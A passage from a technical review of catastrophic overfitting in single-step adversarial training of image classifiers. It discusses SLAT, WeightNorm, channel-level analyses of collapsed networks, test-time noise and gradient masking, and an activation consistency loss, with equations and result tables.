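Another line of work perturbed the hidden activations themselves. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) did this with gradients saved from the previous batch, which were computed on different images. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) attacked hidden layers in networks already adversarially trained. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) perturbed hidden activations to counter catastrophic overfitting. They called their method single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), where "latent" means hidden.

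SLAT relies on gradients that FGSM computes anyway. On its way to the pixels, the backward pass yields the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations h_k. SLAT turns these gradients into perturbations r_k of size η_k:

$$r_k = \eta_k\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The next forward pass starts from the FGSM example and adds r_k to the activations at each chosen layer. The network then trains on the resulting loss. No term compares two versions of the image, but a penalty appears when one expands the loss to first order:

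$$L_{\mathrm{perturbed}} \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_k r_k\cdot\nabla_{h_k}L = L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_k \eta_k\,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}L\big\|_1$$

The last step holds because any number times its sign is its absolute value. The sum includes the input and the chosen hidden layers. Lowering the perturbed loss therefore also shrinks the gradients at those layers, without the double backpropagation that an explicit gradient penalty would need.

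Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients make the loss surface more nearly linear. They approximate the curvature by the product of the gradient with itself, which is a strong assumption, and the expansion above is only accurate if the loss is already close to linear. The measurements are more convincing. After training, the SLAT network had smaller gradients at the perturbed layers than networks trained with other methods, and its loss rose almost in a straight line along the attack direction.

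The main experiment, which included tests on CIFAR-10, used a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with perturbations at the input and at the end of each of the network's first two layer groups.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 100 min |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 105 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 298 min |
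| PGD-7 | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383 min |

SLAT prevented the collapse in roughly the time of plain FGSM training and came within two points of GradAlign. It also trailed GradAlign slightly under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (23.02% against 24.07%) and Tiny ImageNet (16.38% against 18.34%). Training with GradAlign collapsed at the published weight of 0.2, so Park and Lee raised it to 1.0 for this comparison. Baselines like this one vary a lot between papers. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports only 39.44% for GradAlign under AutoAttack on the same kind of network. Differences of a few points therefore mean little unless they come from the same experiment.

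Which layers were perturbed mattered more than how many. When Park and Lee moved the hidden perturbations from the first two layer groups to the last two, robust accuracy fell to zero. Perturbing all four groups gave 47.3% under PGD-50, about the same as perturbing the first two alone, but clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They conjecture that linearity has to be restored in the early part of the network. This makes sense because a perturbation in a late layer only tests the layers after it, so the earlier layers can still make the loss surface bend sharply.

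### WeightNorm

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, brought the comparison between clean and attacked features to the problem of catastrophic overfitting. Their penalty, WeightNorm, adds this term to the FGSM loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_1$$

In principle, f can be the output of any layer. With the logits, the term becomes a form of adversarial logit pairing. Li and colleagues chose the first convolution, where the formula becomes much simpler. A convolution is linear, so with ω₁ for the weights of its filters,

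$$f_{\omega_1}(x+\delta)-f_{\omega_1}(x) = \omega_1*(x+\delta)-\omega_1*x = \omega_1*\delta$$

The image cancels out, as would any constant the layer adds, leaving only the filters' response to the perturbation. This only works before the first activation function, because after that the effect of δ depends on the image.

The simplified penalty is easy to mistake for an ordinary limit on the size of the weights, which the name also suggests. At position p, the response of channel c is

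$$(\omega_1*\delta)_{c,p} = \sum_{i,q} w_{c,i,q}\,\delta_{i,p+q}$$

where i runs over the three colours and q over the nine positions in a 3×3 filter, 27 weights in all. Plain FGSM sets every entry of δ to plus or minus ε. If the signs of δ match those of the weights, all the products add up and the response is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the signs are random, most of them cancel. For 27 weights of equal size, the matched response is about five times (√27) the typical random one. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on filters that pick out patterns in the attack, and lightly on filters that average those patterns away.

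This fits what Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in a small network, where they traced the collapse to a single edge-detecting filter. That filter grew considerably after the collapse, while an ordinary filter they tracked only shrank. WeightNorm directly discourages such growth. A general limit on weights seems less effective. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights regardless of the attack, did not prevent the collapse, and that clipping the weights only partly helped.

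There is one complication, which is that δ also depends on the network's weights. Differentiating the penalty in full would require a term for how δ changes as the weights change:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big\|\omega_1*\delta(\theta)\big\|_1 = \underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big\|\omega_1*\delta\big\|_1}_{\delta\text{ held constant}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial\|\omega_1*\delta\|_1}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}}_{\text{through the attack}}$$

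Computing the second term would require double backpropagation, as in GradAlign. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating δ as a constant, so the penalty changes only the first layer's filters and adds very little to the training time. With FGSM, the omitted term is usually zero anyway, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero and a small change in the weights usually leaves δ unchanged.

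A network can shrink all its first-layer filters and amplify their output in later layers, which reduces the penalty without making the network more robust. The loss does not prevent this, so only experiments can show whether WeightNorm works.

### How well WeightNorm works

Li and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with a different order of operations within each block, for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They then tried the larger WideResNet-34-10. All figures below are robust accuracies. GradNorm is their version of a penalty on the length of the input gradient.

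| Training method | PreActResNet-18, PGD-50 | PreActResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, PGD-50 | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.4% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM with WeightNorm | 46.9% | 42.8% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| FGSM with GradNorm | 45.9% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 46.1% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| PGD-10 | 51.9% | 48.2% | 55.2% | 52.2% |

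On the smaller network, WeightNorm was within 0.7 points of GradAlign under PGD-50 and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. But the random start did not collapse there either, so WeightNorm beat it by less than two points and lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy. The larger network is the better test, because the random start failed completely and WeightNorm did not. GradAlign's lead there grew to 4.4 points under PGD-50, but only to 2.0 under AutoAttack. Three of the methods gained more than three points under PGD-50 from the larger network, while WeightNorm gained nothing, possibly because its penalty reaches only the first layer and so leaves more of a deeper network unconstrained.

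At a perturbation budget of 16/255, WeightNorm kept 25.1% accuracy under PGD-50 and 59.3% on clean images, while plain FGSM training fell to zero robust accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test GradAlign or use AutoAttack at this budget. GradAlign reached 28.88% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, but with a different training schedule. Its accuracy fell by eight points under AutoAttack, so the 25.1% figure probably overstates WeightNorm's robustness.

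On CIFAR-100, WeightNorm had a clean accuracy of 52.8% and a robust accuracy of 23.1% under PGD-50. There is again no GradAlign figure, but three of the simpler tricks in the paper had higher robust accuracy: hiding a random subset of pixels while computing the attack (25.3%), moving the first convolution's filters two pixels at a time instead of one (25.2%), and using a smoother activation function (25.7%).

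WeightNorm prevented the collapse for all penalty weights that Li and colleagues tried between 6 and 12. They describe the method as robust to the choice of weight, but this range is only twofold, whereas GradAlign worked over a sixteenfold range at 16/255.

The WeightNorm penalty added no robustness when other tricks already kept training stable. On the smaller network, pixel masking alone reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD-50, and adding WeightNorm lowered this to 46.9%, the same as WeightNorm alone. The wider filter steps and smooth activation together reached 49.8%, or 49.6% with WeightNorm.

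These results, like those for SLAT, suggest that the early layers are a good place to intervene, but they do not show that the collapse begins there. Weakening the first layer's response to δ reduces the disturbance reaching every later layer, so it could prevent a failure that starts much deeper in the network.

### A random reference point

Dong and colleagues, Liu and JaJa, and Li and colleagues measured how much hidden features changed from those of the clean image. GradAlign and Jia and colleagues' ablation had used a randomly perturbed image as the reference, but for gradients and outputs rather than hidden activations.

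At the first convolution, it is easy to see what such a comparison would change. With x + δ0 as the reference instead of x, the difference between the features becomes

$$\omega_1*(x+\delta)-\omega_1*(x+\delta_0) = \omega_1*(\delta-\delta_0)$$

The filters' responses to the image and the starting noise cancel, leaving only their response to the gradient step. A penalty that uses the clean image as its reference also includes the response to the noise. In deeper layers, the cancellation is not exact because the activation functions mix the effects of image, noise and attack.

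Some work on hidden perturbations used randomness in other ways. Park and Lee combined SLAT with a random start and got 44.95% accuracy under PGD-50, two percentage points less than without it. They suspected that the drop came from computing the hidden perturbations from the clean image rather than the noisy one. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) added random noise to hidden activations in image and text models as a control for crafted perturbations of the same size, and found that the crafted ones usually gave a better trade-off between clean and robust performance. Both studies trained the network on the noise, but neither included a loss term comparing how the noise and an attack affected the activations.

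## The 2024 finding that a few channels carry the attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse of a tiny network to a single filter but could not identify similar filters in deep networks. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found something similar in ResNet-18, a channel near the input that responds mainly to the attack. Zhao and colleagues agree that a few channels are responsible, but they select those channels differently and give a different explanation of how the attack fools the network.

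### Perturbations that carry the label

An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, the network's weights and the label used in the loss. He and colleagues call the information it contains about the network "self-information". This includes information about the label, because the gradient passes through the final layer, where each class has its own weights. A network could therefore learn to recover the label from the perturbation and classify FGSM examples correctly without using the image. They call this "self-fitting".

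To test for it, they gave every image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network then predicted it:

$$x_{\mathrm{random}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{random}})\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a network that classifies by content should agree with random labels about 10% of the time, and less after the attack, which is meant to make the chosen label less likely. After the collapse, a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 agreed with the random labels over 90% of the time. At 8/255, the usual budget, the rate peaked at about 40%, so the image still mattered a good deal. The rate also climbed gradually, while robustness vanished suddenly. Some of the self-fitting may therefore have resulted from continued training after the collapse rather than triggered it.

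In the same paper, He and colleagues examined how the shortcut depends on step size by attacking a single test image once for each of the ten labels and gradually lengthening the step. Short steps made the chosen label less likely, as an attack should, but steps close to the full budget made it more likely, whichever label they chose. One collapsed network classified 75.9% of clean images correctly but 99.3% of FGSM examples, so the perturbations were helping it rather than simply becoming harmless.

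He and colleagues then looked for the channels responsible. They recorded the activations of FGSM examples after the first convolution, its normalisation step and its ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They ranked the channels by variance, reasoning that a channel whose values vary more carries more information. After the collapse, a few channels had much higher variance than before, and many others had almost none. They removed the channel with the highest variance and measured accuracy again.

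| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | FGSM accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, stable | 75.2%, 74.8% | 50.0%, 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, collapsed | 75.9%, 76.3% | 99.3%, 13.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, stable | 76.4%, 56.5% | 51.2%, 31.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, collapsed | 79.2%, 68.8% | 99.5%, 7.1% |

In ResNet-18, removing one channel out of 64 eliminated most of the FGSM accuracy but barely changed clean accuracy. (The paper reports the clean change as a gain of 0.4 points in one place and a loss of 0.4 in another.) But in the wider network, which has only 16 channels at this point, the channel used to recognise the attack also contributed about ten points of clean accuracy. The training setup may exaggerate the effect, because He and colleagues turned off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, to make the collapse reproducible. Without weight decay, one channel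 could dominate more easily.

They also continued training after setting the removed channel's weights to zero. The network quickly regained some accuracy against PGD attacks, kept it for a few epochs and then collapsed again. Training can evidently recreate the shortcut, so the removed channel seems to be where the shortcut had formed rather than its underlying cause.

If the network can recover the label from an FGSM example, as self-fitting implies, a penalty that includes such an example might not remove the shortcut. The evidence for this is mixed. He and colleagues report that aligning the gradients at the clean image and the FGSM example did not prevent the collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that this version of GradAlign worked about as well as the original.

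### Measuring the change at five points

High variance across a dataset is an imperfect sign that a channel carries attack information, because useful image features also vary a lot. For example, a channel that responds to wheels will be strong for trucks and weak for birds. Zhao and colleagues instead compared the same image with and without the attack, which removes the differences between images.

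They chose five measurement points in ResNet-18, labelled A to E, each directly after a ReLU. With h_i(x) for all the activations at point i and M for the number of training images, the activation difference at that point is

$$V_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\big\|h_i(x)-h_i(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

V settled at a small value at points A, B and C while training was stable, then rose suddenly at all three when accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Zhao and colleagues report similar curves for other datasets and networks.

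The curves have one value per epoch, which is too coarse to show whether the activations or the robustness changed first, since the whole collapse took about a fifth of an epoch in Pan's run. V also depends on the scale of the activations, so it would double if every activation doubled, even if the attack were no more effective. V is a good indicator of the collapse, but the curves alone are weak evidence about its cause.

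Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, independently found that earlier layers distort sooner and more severely during the collapse. This fits the jumps at A to C if those points are nearest the input, as the lettering suggests.

To find out whether the whole layer changes or only part of it, Zhao and colleagues computed a score for each channel k:

$$V_{i,k}(x,x+\delta)=\big\|h_{i,k}(x)-h_{i,k}(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

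$$T_{i,k}=\tanh\!\Big(100\cdot\sum_{x}\frac{V_{i,k}(x,x+\delta)}{N\cdot H\cdot W}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the test images, N is the number of channels, and H and W are the height and width of each channel's map. Tanh maps the result to between 0 and 1, which makes small differences easier to see but compresses large ones. A channel scoring 0.99 has about 26 times the underlying difference of a channel scoring 0.1, and above 0.99, channels get almost the same score even when their underlying differences are very unequal.

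In the collapsed network, most channels at point A had low scores and a few had very high ones. In stable training, all the scores were close to zero. The high scores also came from the same channels for different attacked images, which suggests that these channels respond to something the perturbations have in common. If the attack mainly altered image content, one would expect it to affect different channels for a bird and a truck.

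### Switching channels off

If a few channels carry the attack, removing them should make it less effective. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a network that had collapsed during training at 12/255. They set to zero every channel at point A whose score exceeded a threshold α₂:

$$h_{A,k}(x+\delta)\leftarrow 0 \quad\text{if}\quad T_{A,k}>\alpha_2$$

A threshold of 1 removes nothing, and lower thresholds remove more channels. The researchers attacked the original network with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack), then tested the masked networks on the resulting images.

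With the threshold at 0.99, accuracy on attacked images improved markedly and clean accuracy dropped only slightly. Lowering it to 0.5 continued the trend. At 0.1 clean accuracy fell sharply, so the mask was removing channels that the network needed to recognise ordinary images. A comparison run removed as many channels as the 0.5 threshold did but chose them by variance, as He and colleagues had done. Accuracy was then lower on both clean and attacked images. At least in this network, activation difference is therefore better than variance for finding channels that matter to the attack but not to normal classification.

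Zhao and colleagues describe the failure as "feature coverage" rather than "feature destruction". They argue that the perturbation adds strong signals in a few channels, which mask the image's own features in later layers but leave them largely intact. Removing channels restored the correct answer, which it could not have done if the attack had destroyed those features.

Every mask reduced clean accuracy somewhat, so they do not claim that the network has entirely separate channels for images and attacks. Lin and colleagues likewise found that removing what they call pseudo-robust shortcuts from a collapsed network restored only part of its robustness.

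The masking results are compatible with the opposite effect found by He and colleagues, where removing a channel lowered FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%. When an FGSM perturbation matches the attack used in training, the channel's response favours the correct label, so removing the channel lowers accuracy. A different or larger perturbation can make the same channels favour a wrong label, in which case removing them raises accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested at 16/255, a larger budget than the one used in training.

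The masking test supports the claim that these particular attacks act through a few channels, but it does not show that removing those channels makes the network robust. The attacks came from the unmasked network, so they target channels that the mask then removes. An attacker who knew about the mask would compute new gradients through the remaining channels and could well find other perturbations that work.

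In 2026, Zhao and different co-authors revised the account in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They pointed out that collapsed networks classify FGSM training examples at least as well as clean images. The attack signal therefore cannot always override the image, and the network may use features of both the attack and the image, or of the image alone.

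### Causing the collapse on purpose

Masking changes a network that has already collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also intervened during training, at a budget of 8/255, where their baseline does not normally collapse. They chose the top p% of channels at point B by activation difference, a set C, and added this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{co}} = L(\theta_{-C},\,x+\delta,\,y)\;-\;\frac{\alpha_3}{N\cdot H\cdot W}\sum_{k\in C}V_{B,k}(x+\delta,\,x+\delta_0)$$

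θ₋C stands for the network with the channels in C set to zero. The first part trains the rest of the network to classify attacked images correctly without those channels. The second part has a minus sign, so training lowers the loss by making the chosen channels respond more differently to the crafted perturbation δ and the random perturbation δ₀. With the sign reversed and all channels included, this second part is the loss that the same paper uses to prevent the collapse.

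| Channels chosen at point B | Result |
|---|---|
| Top 1% by activation difference | No collapse |
| Top 10% by activation difference | Collapse |
| Top 20% by activation difference | Training did not converge |
| Top 10% by variance | Training struggled to converge |

In a layer of 64 channels, 10% is about six channels and 1% is less than one, so the intervention in the first row is very small. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to some high-variance channels that mainly carry image content, so enlarging their response disrupts ordinary learning.

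This experiment is stronger evidence than the curves because it changed the activation difference directly and the collapse followed. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the loss directly rewards the network for reacting strongly to an attack, and a network trained that way is likely to lose robustness. The squared difference also has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging it, which may be why the run with 20% of the channels failed. The experiment shows that large activation differences in a few channels can produce a collapse, but an ordinary collapse could still begin elsewhere and produce the same differences along the way.

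### Noise at test time

Collapsed networks classify clean images much better than stable ones do. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep this advantage and recover robustness by adding random noise to every image at test time. The noise at each pixel was uniform between −16/255 and 16/255. The networks below were trained at 12/255, except those trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean accuracy without noise | Clean accuracy with noise |
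|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images only | 94.40% | 80.63% |
| Collapsed | 89.81% | 89.64% |
| Stable | 72.84% | 72.06% |

The noise hardly affected the collapsed network, so Zhao and colleagues reasoned that it might disrupt the finely tuned attack signal in the few sensitive channels while leaving the image's features usable. They call this "attack obfuscation". They added the noise and tested both collapsed networks and networks that their stabilising loss had kept from collapsing, at 16/255. APGD-T is the PGD variant in AutoAttack that targets specific wrong classes.

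| Training budget | Network | Clean | PGD-50 | APGD-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | Collapsed | 88.91% | 38.63% | 41.31% | 19.45% |
| 10/255 | Stable | 76.73% | 28.61% | 21.91% | 20.07% |
| 12/255 | Collapsed | 89.39% | 51.25% | 55.13% | 31.62% |
| 12/255 | Stable | 72.60% | 31.42% | 23.33% | 22.08% |
| 16/255 | Collapsed | 88.45% | 58.48% | 62.03% | 43.53% |
| 16/255 | Stable | 64.08% | 36.83% | 28.62% | 27.37% |

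At the largest training budget, the collapsed network led by 24 points on clean images and by 16 under AutoAttack. The paper bases its suggestion that catastrophic overfitting may not need solving on these results. At 10/255, the lead under AutoAttack disappeared.

The effect appears with more than one training method. When Zhao and colleagues added the noise, the accuracy of a network that had collapsed during FGSM-RS training at 16/255 rose from 0.16% to 46.55% under PGD-50 and from zero to 26.89% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 70.97% to 85.75%, presumably because it had trained only on perturbed images and had become worse at unperturbed ones.

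Accuracy under AutoAttack depends heavily on the amount of noise. For the network trained at 16/255, it was 23.27% with uniform noise of up to 10/255 and 43.53% with uniform noise of up to 16/255. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 12/255 did almost as well, at 41.64%, but larger amounts reduced clean accuracy.

Adding noise did not help the network trained on clean images, which still had 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50. Training on randomly perturbed images did not produce robustness either, and training on images with both a crafted perturbation and extra noise helped much less than adding noise to a collapsed network. In these comparison networks, the attack changed activations across many channels instead of a few.

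Zhao and colleagues also argue that the less robust a network is, the more easily noise disrupts the perturbations that fool it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the network trained on clean images had no robustness and adding noise did not make it robust. Something particular to collapsed networks must be involved, and the concentration of the attack in a few channels is a reasonable candidate.

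### Attacks that allow for the noise

It is well known that random noise at test time can make a network look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) classes such noise as a form of gradient masking. An attacker who computes a gradient with one draw of noise, or with none, may get the wrong direction for the draw the network uses when it classifies the image. The attack can then fail even if some perturbation would work for most draws.

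Their remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws before each step. For added noise, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta+r_j,\,y)$$

where r₁ to r_K are independent draws of the same noise. The attacker needs to know how the defence generates its noise but not which draw it will use. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients of some kind. With EOT and two other techniques, they broke six of these completely and one partly.

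*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) also found that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. In tests of another random defence, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255, when the attacker averaged over 20 random draws instead of 5. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, so testing with ten draws overstated the defence's robustness.

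Zhao and colleagues describe no attack that averages over their noise, but there is reason to think such an attack would do better. If the loss were linear in the pixels, independent noise with a mean of zero would leave the average effect of a crafted perturbation unchanged. Noise can therefore weaken the attack on average only because the loss surface is curved, and in collapsed networks it is sharply curved. Averaging the gradient over the noise smooths out much of this curvature and directs the attacker towards perturbations that still work when noise is added.

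Their own results also contain a warning sign of gradient masking. APGD-T is normally stronger than PGD-50, and it lowered the stable networks' accuracy by 7 to 8 points more. But it lowered the accuracy of the collapsed networks with noise by less than PGD-50 did. The full AutoAttack then reduced the accuracy of the collapsed network trained at 12/255 from 55.13% to 31.62%, while the stable one lost just over a point. The other attacks in AutoAttack evidently found many perturbations that APGD-T had missed. One of them, Square, doesn't use gradients, and Athalye and colleagues list the success of such attacks where gradient-based ones fail as a symptom of masking.

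Repeated attempts may explain part of that gap. The noise can change with each attempt, and the attacker needs only one success. If an image has a 10% chance of misclassification on each draw, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent attempts is about 88%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and recommends avoiding it where possible.

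EOT alone would not be a sufficient test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an averaged attack optimises against the whole distribution of noise, whereas the defence uses one new draw at test time. It treats EOT as a kind of transfer attack, which may miss perturbations that would work against a fixed draw. A sound evaluation would therefore combine several methods. *DIGN* (2026), for example, evaluates another noise-based defence with EOT, AutoAttack, the Square attack and statistics over repeated predictions.

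The remaining check in the 2024 paper is a transfer test. Zhao and colleagues computed adversarial examples on stable networks trained at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and used them to attack a collapsed network at each of those budgets. The examples did little harm, which is evidence against the crudest form of gradient masking.

The test is limited because its adversarial examples come from stable networks. Perturbations tend to transfer best between networks that use similar features, and the stable networks' much lower clean accuracy suggests that they differ a good deal from the collapsed one. Examples from another collapsed network, or from one trained on clean images, would be a harder test. It would still be necessary to attack the collapsed network directly, taking the noise into account, because a network can resist transferred examples and have 0% accuracy against an attacker who has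 its weights.

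## The loss between random and crafted perturbations, and its cost

To prevent the collapse, Zhao and colleagues use the same quantity that they used to cause it. They drop the minus sign, include every channel and add the result to the classification loss on attacked images:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;+\;\frac{\alpha_3}{N\cdot H\cdot W}\sum_{k}V_{i,k}(x+\delta,\,x+\delta_0)$$

V is again the squared distance between two versions of channel k at layer i, and the layer has N channels of H × W activations each. The added term, called the activation consistency loss, is therefore α₃ times the mean squared difference between the layer's activations under the crafted perturbation δ and under its starting point δ₀.

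In a collapsed network, the classification loss is low but the added term is large, because FGSM examples and randomly perturbed images still produce very different activations in at least a few channels.

Squaring makes the term more sensitive to a few large changes than to many small ones. If an attack changes the activations of a 64-channel layer by a total of 64 units at every position, and the change is spread evenly, each channel changes by one unit and the mean square is 1. If the whole change is in a single channel, the mean square is 64. WeightNorm adds up absolute differences, so its penalty would be the same in both cases. The squared version is therefore better suited to a failure that seems to act through a few channels.

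### An example with two pixels

This example uses an image of two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The random perturbation is δ₀ = (0.05, −0.05) and the crafted one is δ = (0.1, −0.1). (These values exceed a budget of 8/255, about 0.03, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The layer has two ReLU channels, each with one weight per pixel. The last row of the table gives alternative weights for the second channel.

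| Channel weights | Activation at x | At x + δ₀ | At x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, −20) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The channel with weights (1, 1) adds the pixels together, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The channel with weights (20, −20) amplifies exactly the pattern in the attack. The last two columns differ by 0 and 2 for these channels, so the squared differences are 0 and 4, and their mean is 2. At α₃ = 200, the setting Zhao and colleagues used across datasets and networks, the penalty is 400. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a classification loss of about 2.3, so a penalty of this size would dominate training.

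With the weights (0.2, −0.2) instead, the difference is 0.02, the mean square is 0.0002 and the penalty is 0.04. Weights 100 times smaller give a penalty 10,000 times smaller. A large penalty weight therefore adds little to the loss in stable training, where it multiplies a number close to zero. Averaging over the layer also reduces the effect of the penalty weight of 200. If one channel out of 64 changes by 1 everywhere and the others stay the same, the penalty is 200/64, or about 3.1.

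Zhao and colleagues conclude that their loss is insensitive to its penalty weight because it approaches zero in stable training. That doesn't quite follow, because a small loss can still have a strong influence. Writing w for the weights of the second channel and u for δ − δ₀, the gradient of the penalty in the example is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,100\,(w\cdot u)^2 = 200\,(w\cdot u)\,u$$

The penalty's gradient is (20, −20) for the large weights and (0.2, −0.2) for the small ones. In both cases it happens to equal the weights, so a gradient step shrinks them by the same proportion. The penalty acts like weight decay in the attack's direction, with strength set by α₃, and this may be part of why α₃ stays small. At some layers, a large α₃ does stop the network from learning.

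The ReLU also affects the penalty. A channel with weights (−20, 20) would output zero at all three points, so it would add nothing to the penalty. That is reasonable, because later layers receive nothing from it. WeightNorm acts before the ReLU and would penalise weights of either sign equally.

### What the loss penalises in deeper layers

At the first convolution, the image and the noise cancel exactly, leaving the response to u, the step that the attack takes from its starting point. Deeper in the network, the same holds approximately. Let J be the layer's Jacobian at x + δ₀, the table of how much each activation changes per unit change in each pixel. Then

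$$h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x+\delta_0)\;\approx\;J\,u$$

and the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha_3}{N\cdot H\cdot W}\,\big\|J\,u\big\|_2^2$$

For a network built from convolutions and ReLUs, the approximation is exact if no ReLU up to that layer switches on or off between the two points. Training can reduce the penalty by making the layer respond less to the attack's step, without reducing its response to everything else.

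A clean reference point gives a broader penalty. If J is about the same at x as at x + δ₀, the difference becomes J(δ₀ + u), and its square has three parts:

$$\|J\delta_0+Ju\|_2^2 = \|J\delta_0\|_2^2 + 2\,(J\delta_0)\cdot(Ju) + \|Ju\|_2^2$$

The last part is the penalty described earlier, and the first is the response to noise. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a variance of ε²/3 at each pixel, so the first part averages ε²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. It therefore discourages sensitivity in every direction, including those that separate cats from dogs. The middle part would average zero if the attack's step were independent of the noise, but clipping shortens the step wherever the noise already points the same way.

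In the two-pixel example, a clean reference gives differences of 0 and 4, so the penalty is 1,600 instead of the 400 given by the random reference. The example is not typical, because its random point lies halfway between the clean image and the attacked one. With uniform noise and the usual FGSM-RS step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.95ε from the random point to the attacked image and 0.89ε from the clean image to the attacked one. The random reference is therefore slightly farther from the attacked image on average, and any advantage it has comes from the direction it isolates.

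The same expansion explains why the loss avoids the double backpropagation that GradAlign needs. Ju is a directional derivative, and the loss approximates it by subtracting the results of two forward passes, so training needs only first derivatives with respect to the weights.

It is also possible to say how the activation difference limits the attack. To first order, the step from δ₀ to δ changes the classification loss by at most

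$$\big\|\nabla_{h_i}L\big\|_2\cdot\big\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x+\delta_0)\big\|_2$$

If the activation difference is small, the FGSM perturbation can do little harm unless the later layers are very sensitive. A network could therefore reduce the difference without becoming more robust, by shrinking the activations at layer i and amplifying them afterwards, as it could with WeightNorm. A small difference also limits the harm only from the perturbation that FGSM found. It protects against PGD only if the network responds similarly to other perturbations, which the formula does not guarantee.

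### One training step

The main text of the 2024 paper gives the loss but no algorithm. With FGSM-RS as the attack, one step on a batch of images would run as follows.

1. Draw δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε for every pixel.
2. Run x + δ₀ through the network and keep the activations h_i(x + δ₀) at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the classification loss and carry it back to the pixels to obtain the gradient g.
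4. Set δ = Π_ε(δ₀ + α · sign(g)), and treat it as a constant from here on.
5. Run x + δ through the network to obtain the logits and the activations h_i(x + δ).
6. Add the classification loss for x + δ to α₃ times the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations.
7. Carry this total back through the layers and update the weights.

Only the activations kept in step 2 and the extra term in step 6 are new. The rest is single-step adversarial training as Wong and colleagues describe it. The list doesn't specify whether δ₀ is random in the published experiments, or whether step 7 also computes gradients through the activations from step 2. Both details affect what the loss does and how much computation it needs.

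### Random noise or a stored perturbation

Zhao and colleagues describe δ₀ as uniformly random when they introduce the loss, but later call it the initial adversarial perturbation. The first description does not fit FGSM-MEP, their usual baseline, which starts from a stored perturbation.

They chose x + δ₀ as the reference because the network has already processed it while computing δ, which is only true of the attack's starting point. Fresh noise would have required another forward pass, so the FGSM-MEP experiments probably used the stored perturbation as δ₀.

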